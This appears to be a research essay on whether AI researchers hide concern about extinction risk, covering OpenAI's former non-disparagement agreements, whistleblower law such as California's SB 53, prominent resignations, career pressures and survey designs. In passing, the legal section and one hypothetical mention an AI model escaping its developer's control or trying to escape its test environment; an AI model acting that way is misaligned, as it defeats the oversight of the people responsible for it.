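Companies can also review papers before publication and decide who talks to the press. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru says Google fired her after she objected, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper was about harms such as bias and energy use, so a company that objects to bad publicity can also silence critics who have little interest in extinction. In China the government may decide who talks to the press. The Future of Life Institute's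 *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the AI company DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval. The institute also found that DeepSeek's leaders do not discuss extreme risks, but outsiders can't infer much about its researchers' views from that.

Researchers can fear dismissal for raising concerns even when no written rule forbids it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination. As Sayidali et al. note, almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and coworkers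 who are unsure why she lost her job have reason to be careful.

Some employees risk more than their current job by speaking out. A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, normally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Anyone who wants to stay in the field needs a reference, and only a handful of companies train the largest models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that in the San Francisco Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI, so one person's warning can put two careers at risk.

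These pressures can distort the visible share even if they affect researchers regardless of their opinions. Suppose a field has 8,000 university researchers, of whom 30% are concerned at some agreed threshold, and 2,000 company researchers, of whom 60% are. The actual share is 36%. If 5% of each group speak in public, the visible share is also 36%. If contracts then silence every company researcher, the visible share falls to 30%, and r is 0.76. Suppose instead that 20% of company researchers and 40% of university researchers are concerned. The actual share is still 36%, but the same contracts raise the visible share to 40%, and r is about 1.2. The direction of the distortion depends on whether the silenced researchers are more or less concerned than those who can still speak.

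### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented restriction is the exit agreement OpenAI used until May 2024. Kelsey Piper of Vox first reported it after several people who worked on safety had left the company, including Jan Leike, who led its "superalignment" team. According to her description, quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper said was likely worth millions of dollars.

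Departing employees received the threat in their exit paperwork. A separation letter, which Hasnain quotes from Piper's second report, told them to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. Some had only a week to choose between their equity and their freedom to speak, according to Gizmodo.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he accepted that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so, said he hadn't known about it, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embrassed running openai". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox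 then obtained company documents that contained the provisions and had Altman's and Kwon's signatures. The signatures don't prove that either executive read every clause, but they make the claim of ignorance harder to accept.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May 2024, releasing most of them from non-disparagement clauses and promising not to cancel vested units whether or not they had signed. The company also told current staff about the change and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers.

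OpenAI apparently never carried out the threat, but the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out. The secrecy meant that before May 2024, outsiders could not tell a former employee who had nothing to say about OpenAI from one who had signed away the right to say it. Because OpenAI had paid for silence, the silence of employees who left between 2019 and 2024 is not good evidence that they were content.

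We know of one person who refused to sign, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues report that his refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. He was worried enough to take that risk, but someone only moderately worried might well have signed and kept the money. The amount of money at stake therefore affects which views outsiders hear, as well as how many. When speaking puts $2 million at risk, the people who speak are mostly those with extreme opinions, unusual principles or other savings.

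### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days after OpenAI's message, Kokotajlo and 12 other people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter lists risks ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could cause human extinction, without saying how likely any of them is. It argues that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments don't supervise the companies effectively. The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it concerns illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

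They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no retaliation through vested pay or shares.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent body.
3. Freedom to raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed.

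The last is the most radical because it would let employees breach confidentiality. But the signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first.

Six of the 13 signers were anonymous. All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names, while five of the seven former OpenAI employees gave theirs. The two signers from Google DeepMind, one current and one former, were also named. This is roughly what we would expect if employees feared OpenAI more while they still worked there, but the group is tiny and its members chose one another.

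The 2026 employee letter criticised no employer, and only 24% of its first signers were anonymous, compared with 46% here. Employees seem to fear criticising their own company much more than saying that AI is dangerous. If so, contracts and managers suppress complaints about company conduct more than opinions about extinction, and only the suppression of those opinions directly affects the visible share of concerned researchers.

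The release of 23 May freed a large group of people on one day, so it could serve as a natural experiment, but the letter alone isn't enough to show its effect. Kokotajlo had never signed the agreement, so the message didn't free him, and the signers had probably begun work on the letter before the message arrived. A proper test would count both warnings and complaints of hype by OpenAI's former staff in the year before the release and the year after, to see which opinions the clause had kept them from voicing.

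Companies have since made some changes. OpenAI publishes its policy on raising concerns, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The campaign page *Call on AI Companies* found that five of the six companies it examined did not publish theirs. Elon Musk's xAI promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but only for reports of non-compliance made inside the company and reports of "imminent threats to public safety" made to government agencies. Neither category covers an employee's concern that a company following all its own rules will cause a catastrophe in eight years.

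### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first of these laws written with the largest AI developers in mind. It protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

That danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. LawAI's lawyers complain that a risk of 49 deaths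 would apparently not qualify, and that the toll of a new kind of accident is hard to estimate in advance.

LawAI thinks a court might read the law as covering anyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The law doesn't protect contractors, though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It doesn't protect evaluation firms either, which matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating. The employee can also sue, and the law makes that easier than usual. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by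 clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 closed this gap for large developers by requiring them to publish and follow their safety frameworks, so employees who report a breach are now reporting a legal violation.

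No equivalent federal law exists. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, and private-sector protections mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to pass a stronger version, still described these as proposals in August 2026. Efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

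Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site on AI risk, this protection starts in August 2026, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors and relatives. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

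| Rule | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, danger without a violation | Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company |
| California law, including SB 53, violations | All employees | A breach of the law | Government agencies, managers |
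| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, plus contractors in the 2026 version | Legal violations and substantial and specific dangers | Government, employer |
| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Infringements of the Act | Employer, authorities, the public in limited cases |

None of these rules covers general worry. A researcher might think that superintelligence, whoever builds it, has a 20% chance of ending humanity. That danger is substantial, but it isn't specific to one company's activities, and nobody has broken a law by creating it. She would have a better case if she knew that a particular model had tried to escape its test environment and that managers had ignored this.

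SB 53 also does not protect a covered employee who takes her concern to a newspaper or posts it online. Reports under the law are exempt from public records requests, though the attorney general must publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027. Even a whistleblower law that worked perfectly would add almost nothing to the share of concerns that become visible, because its purpose is to get information to officials.

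### People who resigned, and people who didn't

The most widely read resignation so far was Jacob Coxon's in September 2026. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

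In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises Coxon's argument that the companies' safety work can't withstand the pressure it is under, and that researchers see the danger but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also said that some people developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He did not say that the safety work was fake. Fortune's account mentions no contract or manager that had kept him quiet. If Coxon is right about his colleagues, many of them stay silent because they have persuaded themselves to stay, and a better contract wouldn't change that.

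He also left the industry, so he no longer needed a reference from anyone in it. SB 53 would have given him little protection, because a researcher who trains models is probably not a covered employee and a post on X isn't a report to the attorney general.

The reaction inside Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the hidden-concern account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's stress-testing of alignment (whether its models reliably do what people intend), put extinction risk above 10% in a post replying to Coxon. The post began, "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic was trying its best. Fortune counted two current employees who publicly agreed with Coxon. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that Hubinger stayed in his job. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

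OpenAI's record is more mixed. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report from 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. The employees had warned only managers, so the public did not hear their concerns until the newspaper reported them. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, studied six named insiders and found that most had also raised their concerns internally first.

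In 2025 several former OpenAI employees also spoke out, mostly about how the company was run. Fortune reported on a group that publicly opposed OpenAI's plan to end the non-profit's control over the development of AGI. Nolan (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", in which two watchdog groups collected insider accounts and legal documents that questioned the company's commitment to safety. Critics of a company's governance may or may not think extinction is likely, so their number is a poor guide to how many researchers do.

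AIWI also found that three of its six insiders later founded organisations, one still works for the company he or she criticised, and one won in court but can't find a job. It then identified 16 more cases, between March 2025 and February 2026, in which insiders took safety concerns to journalists anonymously. The larger number in a single year could mean that more people are worried, more are afraid to give their names, or more reporters are covering AI. AIWI can only study people who came forward, so its cases can't show how many stayed quiet.

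### When the boss is worried too

The heads of the largest AI companies are among the most prominent people warning of catastrophe, which sceptics can cite against the idea that researchers' concerns are hidden. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman agreed the same day, and Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it. At these companies, employees who doubt the danger may be the ones under pressure to keep quiet.

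Nobody has documented this pressure as well as Piper documented OpenAI's contracts. That may be because it's weak, or because it leaves fewer traces. A sceptic who leaves Anthropic for an employer less worried about AI risk is unlikely to write a widely read farewell post. Selection before hiring probably has more effect than pressure afterwards, since people who find talk of extinction silly have good reasons not to apply.

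Leaders' warnings also change with circumstances. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) reports that in 2023 Altman signed the statement on extinction risk and asked senators for federal licensing, and that in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. His private opinion may have changed much less than his testimony. At Google, according to the institute's other review, DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews but the parent company's leaders don't, so a researcher there could reasonably be unsure which example to follow.

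Companies have reasons both to encourage and to discourage talk of danger. It can make a product sound powerful, which is why some people dismiss it as marketing. Coxon felt the need to say that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". It can also cost companies money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* explains that a company's own documents can help establish negligence in court if they show that it knew of a harm and did nothing. Joint calls for caution can also lead to antitrust claims. After the September statements, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

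The UCL survey is the main evidence on how company researchers differ from others. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms more often think the public worries too much. This seems at first to count against the hidden-concern account, since employees risk little by answering a survey and could have used it to express more alarm. If the answers reflect their real opinions, silencing company researchers would make the visible share of concerned researchers too high, as in the second version of the invented field above.

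But the question was about the public's worries, which include customer service and fake news, and a researcher can think people worry too much about chatbots and too little about superintelligence. "Firms" also includes any company that employs someone who has posted an AI paper, so the result may be weak evidence about the few firms that build the most capable systems. Company researchers named job losses as their main worry slightly more often than university researchers did (9% against 7%), so they were not uniformly protective of their industry. But almost none of them named environmental damage, against 2% of university researchers. They may have thought it unimportant, or they may have absorbed their employers' view of it.

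### Telling suppressed worry from absent worry

Reports that staff are privately alarmed go back years. In March 2024, someone who co-wrote a government-commissioned report told TIME that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate" (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). We can't tell from that phrase whether 5% of the staff were concerned or 50%.

AIWI is running an anonymous survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees have, what stops them from raising those concerns and which channels they would use. The survey takes five to 15 minutes, and every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey,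 and AIWI plans to publish a report.

The results should show which barriers matter most to respondents, but they will be much less useful for estimating how many employees are worried. A survey about barriers to speaking up, from an organisation that helps whistleblowers, will mainly attract people who have met such barriers, and AIWI can't avoid this with a vague invitation like the one Grace used. AIWI's privacy promises also seem inconsistent, because it promises "no metadata collection" but later says on the same page that its team monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The most cautious employees, whose answers matter most, are the most likely to notice this.

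Interviews can also protect researchers by keeping them anonymous. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) anonymised all its interviews, and gave participants 48 hours to change their answers or ask for their transcript to appear under their own name. A future study could record who chose to be named and compare their opinions with those of participants who stayed anonymous. If people are hiding worry about AI risk, worried participants would be less likely to choose to be named.

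Anonymity may not be enough for staff to speak honestly, because they have shares in the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research suggesting that groups behave less honestly when they share a reward, and all employees share the gain when their company's valuation rises. Some may also doubt an employer's promise of anonymity.

Survey researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hold a view without asking anyone to reveal whether they hold it. A company, or an outside team with its staff list, picks 1,000 researchers and splits them at random into two groups of 500. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than two years", and each person reports only how many are true. The second group does the same with those four plus a fifth: "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI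 will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.4, the difference of 0.5 means that about 50% of the second group agree with the fifth statement.

The team would also ask another 500 researchers the same question directly, with their names attached. If 30% of them agree, against 50% in the list experiment, about 20% of researchers are hiding their concern. If the two figures match, the silent researchers are mostly unworried, or at least not afraid to say what they think. If more researchers express concern under their own names than in the list experiment, employees are overstating their worry to fit in, as we would expect if they are penalized for doubting the risks.

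With groups of this size and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error on the gap would be about 13 percentage points, so the method could detect widespread concealment but not a small amount. Researchers would also need to survey several companies, because the pressure at Anthropic may be in the opposite direction from the pressure at Meta. xAI's safety framework already mentions surveying employees for their views on future developments in AI, and adding a statement to a list in that survey would take almost no extra effort.

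## Career stage and the cost of speaking

Doctoral students depend on supervisors for references, on anonymous reviewers for publication, and on hiring committees that choose among dozens of similar candidates. These people's opinions can affect a student's career even though students rarely sign contracts that forbid criticism of AI companies. A retired professor no longer depends on them. If researchers risk less by voicing concern about extinction as they get older, the worried researchers whom the public hears will be older and better known than worried researchers in general.

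### From doctoral student to retired professor

Early in a career, a researcher's reputation rests on a few papers, so one opinion that colleagues find silly can count for a lot. The risk of speaking out probably peaks between the PhD and a permanent post, when researchers move from one short contract to the next. In the United States, an assistant professor usually has about six years to win tenure, a post the university can't easily end, and the decision depends partly on letters from senior people in the field. Someone who expects two of the letter-writers to regard extinction from AI as science fiction has a good reason to wait until after the decision to express concern about it.

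Tenure removes the threat of dismissal, but professors still need grants, and their students need jobs, often at the companies that a warning would embarrass. According to GZERO Media, Yoshua Bengio worries that commercial incentives now extend from company executives down to academic laboratories.

The rewards for speaking also grow with seniority. Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, told the Reuters Institute that "part of my role is to be a commentator" on AI. For a postdoc, an afternoon with a reporter only takes time away from the next paper.

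Reporters also prefer people whose importance they don't have to explain. The Associated Press's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) noted that Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger were all sounding alarms about AI, but that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention. Insiders don't have to be senior to get this attention. Jacob Coxon was 27 when his resignation posts spread widely, and his employers' names probably established his importance, as a Turing Award does for Bengio.

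Fame also makes it easier to recover from a misquotation. In May 2023 a BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio replied in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had never said so, and explained at length what he had meant. A misquoted student would reach far fewer people with a correction, and future employers would find the headline first.

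### Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google

In a June 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said that he left Google in 2023 "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn about AI, although the usual story is that he quit in order to give that warning. He focused on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction.

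A year later, Hinton gave the podcaster Steven Bartlett a fuller account of why he left Google, which The Singju Post transcribed. He was 75, wanted to retire and was making more mistakes when he programmed. Only the exact timing had to do with speaking out, since he wanted to talk freely about AI safety at an MIT Technology Review conference. When Bartlett asked whether he could have done that while at Google, Hinton said yes, and that Google had encouraged him to stay and do whatever he liked on AI safety. But "you kind of censor yourself," he explained. It felt wrong to say things that would damage his employer, even if he could get away with it.

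Hinton did not leave Google in protest. DW reports that he tweeted at the time that he had left to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". Fortune (2023) reports that he also called Google a "proper steward" of the technology in an interview with The New York Times. In 2025 he still approved of Google's decision to hold back its early chatbots, though he suggested that the company may have been protecting its reputation.

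Hinton describes holding back out of loyalty, which requires no contract or threat. Loyalty probably restrains contented employees more than angry ones, and it may be strongest in famous people. Hinton could embarrass Google with one interview, whereas a junior engineer's opinion about extinction would hardly have affected the company. So even if Hinton held back, we can't assume that his junior colleagues held back more.

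Hinton also had money. He told Bartlett that he needed several million dollars to be sure his son, who has learning difficulties, would never be homeless, and that he couldn't earn that much as an academic. When he was 65, he and two students sold their small company to Google at auction for $44 million. After ten years at Google he could say that his children "have enough money". When Bartlett remarked that other insiders would speak privately but not in public, Hinton said he had an advantage over them because he was older and therefore unemployed.

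Hinton's student years show how dissent can threaten a junior researcher's career. He arrived in Edinburgh in 1972 to work on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, which nearly everyone there considered a waste of time. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, kept telling him his work was nonsense, and many of their meetings were shouting matches. Hinton now thinks he was allowed to stay only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and getting rid of him would have been embarrassing. Their dispute was about method, not the dangers of AI. But students with the same unpopular opinion and less distinguished fathers may have changed topic or left the field, and nobody interviews them about it today.

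### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio spent most of his career in universities and had no large employer to protect. In his 2023 essay he describes a different obstacle. He began research in 1986 and for most of the time since did not think about how others might misuse AI. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of machines more capable than people, and understood the argument intellectually. But he kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way", because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries off.

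When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he later cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed the pause letter in the spring of 2023. He found it painful to change his view because it meant questioning the value of his life's work, and he told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

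Junior researchers mostly face pressure against speaking, while the pressure Bengio describes is against becoming worried at all. That pressure rises with seniority. A second-year student who becomes alarmed can change topic, but a professor has decades of papers and former students to reconsider. The pressure would lower the actual share of senior researchers who are concerned, so a survey that everyone answered honestly would not reveal it. *Why They Disagree* lists a similar argument from Lex Fridman's podcast, that researchers deny or censor their concerns because the risks are unsettling. It also lists one speaker's opposite suspicion, that talk of existential risk comes from men's anxiety about their status.

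### What famous cases say about everyone else

By their own accounts, neither Hinton nor Bengio hid his worry for long, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that many of their colleagues are hiding the same worry. Hinton describes a "eureka month or two" around the release of ChatGPT, when he realised how much better digital systems are than brains at sharing what they learn, and he left Google about five months after the release. Before then, it would have been roughly right to infer from the two men's silence that they weren't very worried.

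In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), Bengio says opinion shifted after the pause letter, and many people had been worried but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged". He knows far more AI researchers than most people do, so his impression deserves some weight. But he doesn't say how many people he means, and those who confide in him are probably more worried than average.

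Memories of who worried about AI risk, and when, are also unreliable. In the same article, Bengio recalls that in the field's early decades "only a few nuts like me" urged caution, but in an essay the previous year he wrote that he had given misuse little thought for most of his career.

Retirement would be a better test if someone counted many cases. AI professors retire every year, and the career risk of speaking out falls sharply on a known date. A team could list everyone who retired from a computer science department between 2015 and 2025 and search for their public statements about extinction risk in the three years before and after. If career pressure had been keeping concerned professors quiet, warnings should rise more after retirement than among colleagues of a similar age who stayed in their posts. The team should also count statements dismissing the risk. Hinton told Bartlett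 that a "surprising number" of former insiders now speak out, but nobody appears to have made this count.

### Stigma and its opposite among junior researchers

Evidence from junior researchers themselves is thin. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. To illustrate why the survey mattered, the paper gives the example of an early-career researcher who avoids an important topic because the community doesn't value it and papers on it might not get past reviewers. The survey did not ask respondents whether this had happened to them.

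In the survey, 36% of the 327 respondents who had recently published at least two papers in the field agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A third of the respondents were doctoral students and 41% were faculty or senior managers. The paper reports higher agreement among women (46%) and underrepresented minorities (53%) but does not compare agreement by rank.

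Only 18% of the survey's respondents said they routinely posted on Twitter, while 58% followed discussions without posting often. The true share of regular posters among researchers was probably lower, because more than a third of respondents had found the survey through Twitter. Most researchers' public silence about extinction is therefore consistent with how rarely they comment in public on any subject.

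In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, more than half of them students or postdocs. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, and 55 of the researchers said whether they would consider working on the problem. Thirteen were potentially interested, and most of those wanted to learn more, or needed a specific research question or an incentive. Most of the others said they had different priorities or skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

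Fear of ridicule was not among the main reasons junior researchers gave for staying out of the debate. People may not admit to it, especially to a stranger who clearly takes the subject seriously. Gates also reports a very low response rate, which tilted the sample towards friendly people. But the answers suggest that many junior researchers stay out simply because it isn't their job.

Some stigma exists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes online arguments in which people call each other "doomer" or "accelerationist". Yet only 17% of its respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and people in industry rejected that statement more firmly than academics did. A student who mentions extinction may meet less contempt at a conference than on social media.

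For some junior researchers, concern about AI risk is a career advantage. AI safety fellowships pay people to study the subject for months, and the larger AI companies employ safety teams. Applicants have an incentive to present themselves as concerned, and those who are accepted join colleagues who expect them to be. A safety researcher who concludes that the danger is small may have to find a new speciality. Elsewhere in AI the pressure can run the other way, as when a worried computer-vision student feels unable to raise the subject with a sceptical supervisor.

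Prominent senior researchers now add to the attraction of working on AI risk. U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* reports that Hinton asks young researchers to compare how many people are improving AI with how many are trying to keep it under control, and then to consider "Where could you make the most impact?" A student who repeats a Nobel laureate's warning risks less embarrassment than one who raised the same fear alone in 2015. The interviews and the survey of language researchers date from before ChatGPT, so they probably overstate any stigma that remains.

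Students also encounter the subject before they choose a career. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that about 40% of students agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, well below the 70% of American voters in the 2023 poll. Students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree than those who hadn't. The class may have raised their concern, or concerned students may have been more likely to take it, but either way they evidently hadn't learned to dismiss the idea there.

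### More worried or only more audible

More senior scientists generally have more contact with the media. The Reuters Institute team notes that decades of research have found that reporters turn to official and elite sources. A 2008 survey of epidemiologists and stem cell researchers in five countries, by Hans Peter Peters and colleagues, found that those who led research and published more had more contact with journalists.

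The Reuters Institute's finding that citations don't predict news mentions seems to contradict this. But nearly all the academics in its sample were well established, so the team couldn't compare professors with students. Of the 12 scholars with more than 30 mentions, 11 had worked as university faculty. The team's statistical model included length of career, but the factsheet gives no result for it.

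The fact that senior researchers speak publicly more often than junior ones doesn't by itself distort the share of public speakers who are concerned. Suppose a field has 9,000 junior and 1,000 senior researchers, and 40% of each group are concerned at some agreed threshold. If 2% of the juniors and 20% of the seniors speak in public, seniors make up 200 of the 380 speakers, but 40% of the speakers are still concerned.

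If career risk halves the chance that a concerned junior speaks, the juniors heard in public would be 36 concerned and 108 unconcerned people, a visible share of 25%, while the seniors would stay at 40%. Senior researchers would appear more worried than junior ones although the two groups are equally concerned. The visible share for the whole field would fall to 34%, which corresponds to a response ratio r of 0.76.

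Seniority may also affect how worried researchers must be before they speak publicly. Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him. A professor can safely raise a 1% risk in public, while a student might wait until the danger seemed likely. If so, the junior researchers who do speak will tend to be the most alarmed among their peers, and outsiders could mistake their views for typical.

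The few comparisons of private opinion suggest that senior researchers are about as worried as their colleagues. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the most cited respondents were about as worried as everyone else, and people with at least 20 years in their area were a little less so. In the 2022 edition, early-career respondents gave somewhat more worried answers. Gates's interviews point slightly the other way, because researchers who rejected the arguments about dangerous AI tended to have a lower h-index, a measure that rises with a person's papers and citations, though age made little difference. Since these differences are small and inconsistent, worried seniors like Hinton and Bengio are probably famous more because senior people are easily heard than because they are more worried.

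Seniority also makes sceptics easier to hear. Fortune (2023) quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as asking "Why slow down the progress of knowledge and science?" According to GZERO Media, Bengio thinks the scientific divide over existential risk is overplayed. He argues that he and LeCun agree the risk is possible but differ over how soon it could arrive and whether companies can contain it. An argument between two award-winners may therefore make the field look older and more divided than it is.

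No published survey appears to compare doctoral students, postdocs and professors at the 10% threshold. Grace's team could partly fill this gap with existing data, because it has collected or estimated how long many of its respondents have worked in research. A new survey could find out who keeps quiet by asking respondents for their probability of extinction, whether they had stated a view in public in the past year, and whether they had ever decided against doing so for the sake of their career. If concerned students had spoken half as often as unconcerned ones, while concerned professors had spoken as often as unconcerned ones, career risk would be the likely explanation. Students who had chosen a safety fellowship would need separate analysis, because speaking may be part of their job.

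## Do researchers misjudge what their colleagues think?

A worried researcher who stays quiet for fear of ridicule is guessing what colleagues think. If most of them privately share the worry, the guess is wrong and the silence is unnecessary. Two social science theories describe how such mistakes arise, and a few survey teams have checked whether people who work on AI make them.

### The spiral of silence

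In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann assumed that most people care more about avoiding isolation than about their own judgement, and so keep checking which opinions around them are common or spreading. In her account, people who believe their side is winning speak up confidently, while those who believe theirs is losing hold back. Everyone then hears more from the side that seems to be winning and less from the other, which makes that side seem even more dominant and leads more of its opponents to fall silent.

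Suppose half of the 100 researchers in a department think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Ten of these concerned researchers share their views, as do 20 of the other 50, so only a third of the people speaking are concerned, even though half the department is. If five of the concerned speakers conclude that they are outnumbered and stop talking, that share falls to a fifth. Other concerned researchers then have more reason to stay quiet, although nobody has changed their mind about the risk.

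To test the theory, Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans to imagine passengers discussing a controversial subject on a long train journey, and whether they would join in. In August 1972 she compared two groups who both expected socialism to establish itself in the country. Of the 229 people who welcomed socialism, 53% would have liked to discuss it, compared with 28% of the 388 who saw it as a danger. Those who welcomed it made up 37% of the two groups combined, but at these rates they would have been about 121 of the 230 people who wanted to talk, or 53%. The gap in willingness to talk remained among people interested in politics.

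She also found exceptions on two subjects, where minorities of 17% to 25% were at least as willing to talk as the majority. She suggested that a long struggle can reduce a losing side to a "hard core" who no longer care what others think, and who seek out people and media that agree with them.

Later research supports the theory, but the average effect is small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and whether they expressed it. In a group where half the people felt outnumbered and half spoke, that would mean 45% of those who felt outnumbered spoke, compared with 55% of the rest. The correlation rose to 0.34, or about 33% compared with 67%, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them personally.

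If 40% of a department were concerned and felt outnumbered, while everyone else felt secure, the smaller effect would cut their visible share to 35% and the larger one to 25%. Colleagues who share an office are probably more like neighbours than strangers. These figures apply better to lunch conversations than to press interviews, because when hardly anyone speaks, the same correlation implies a larger ratio between the two groups' rates of speaking.

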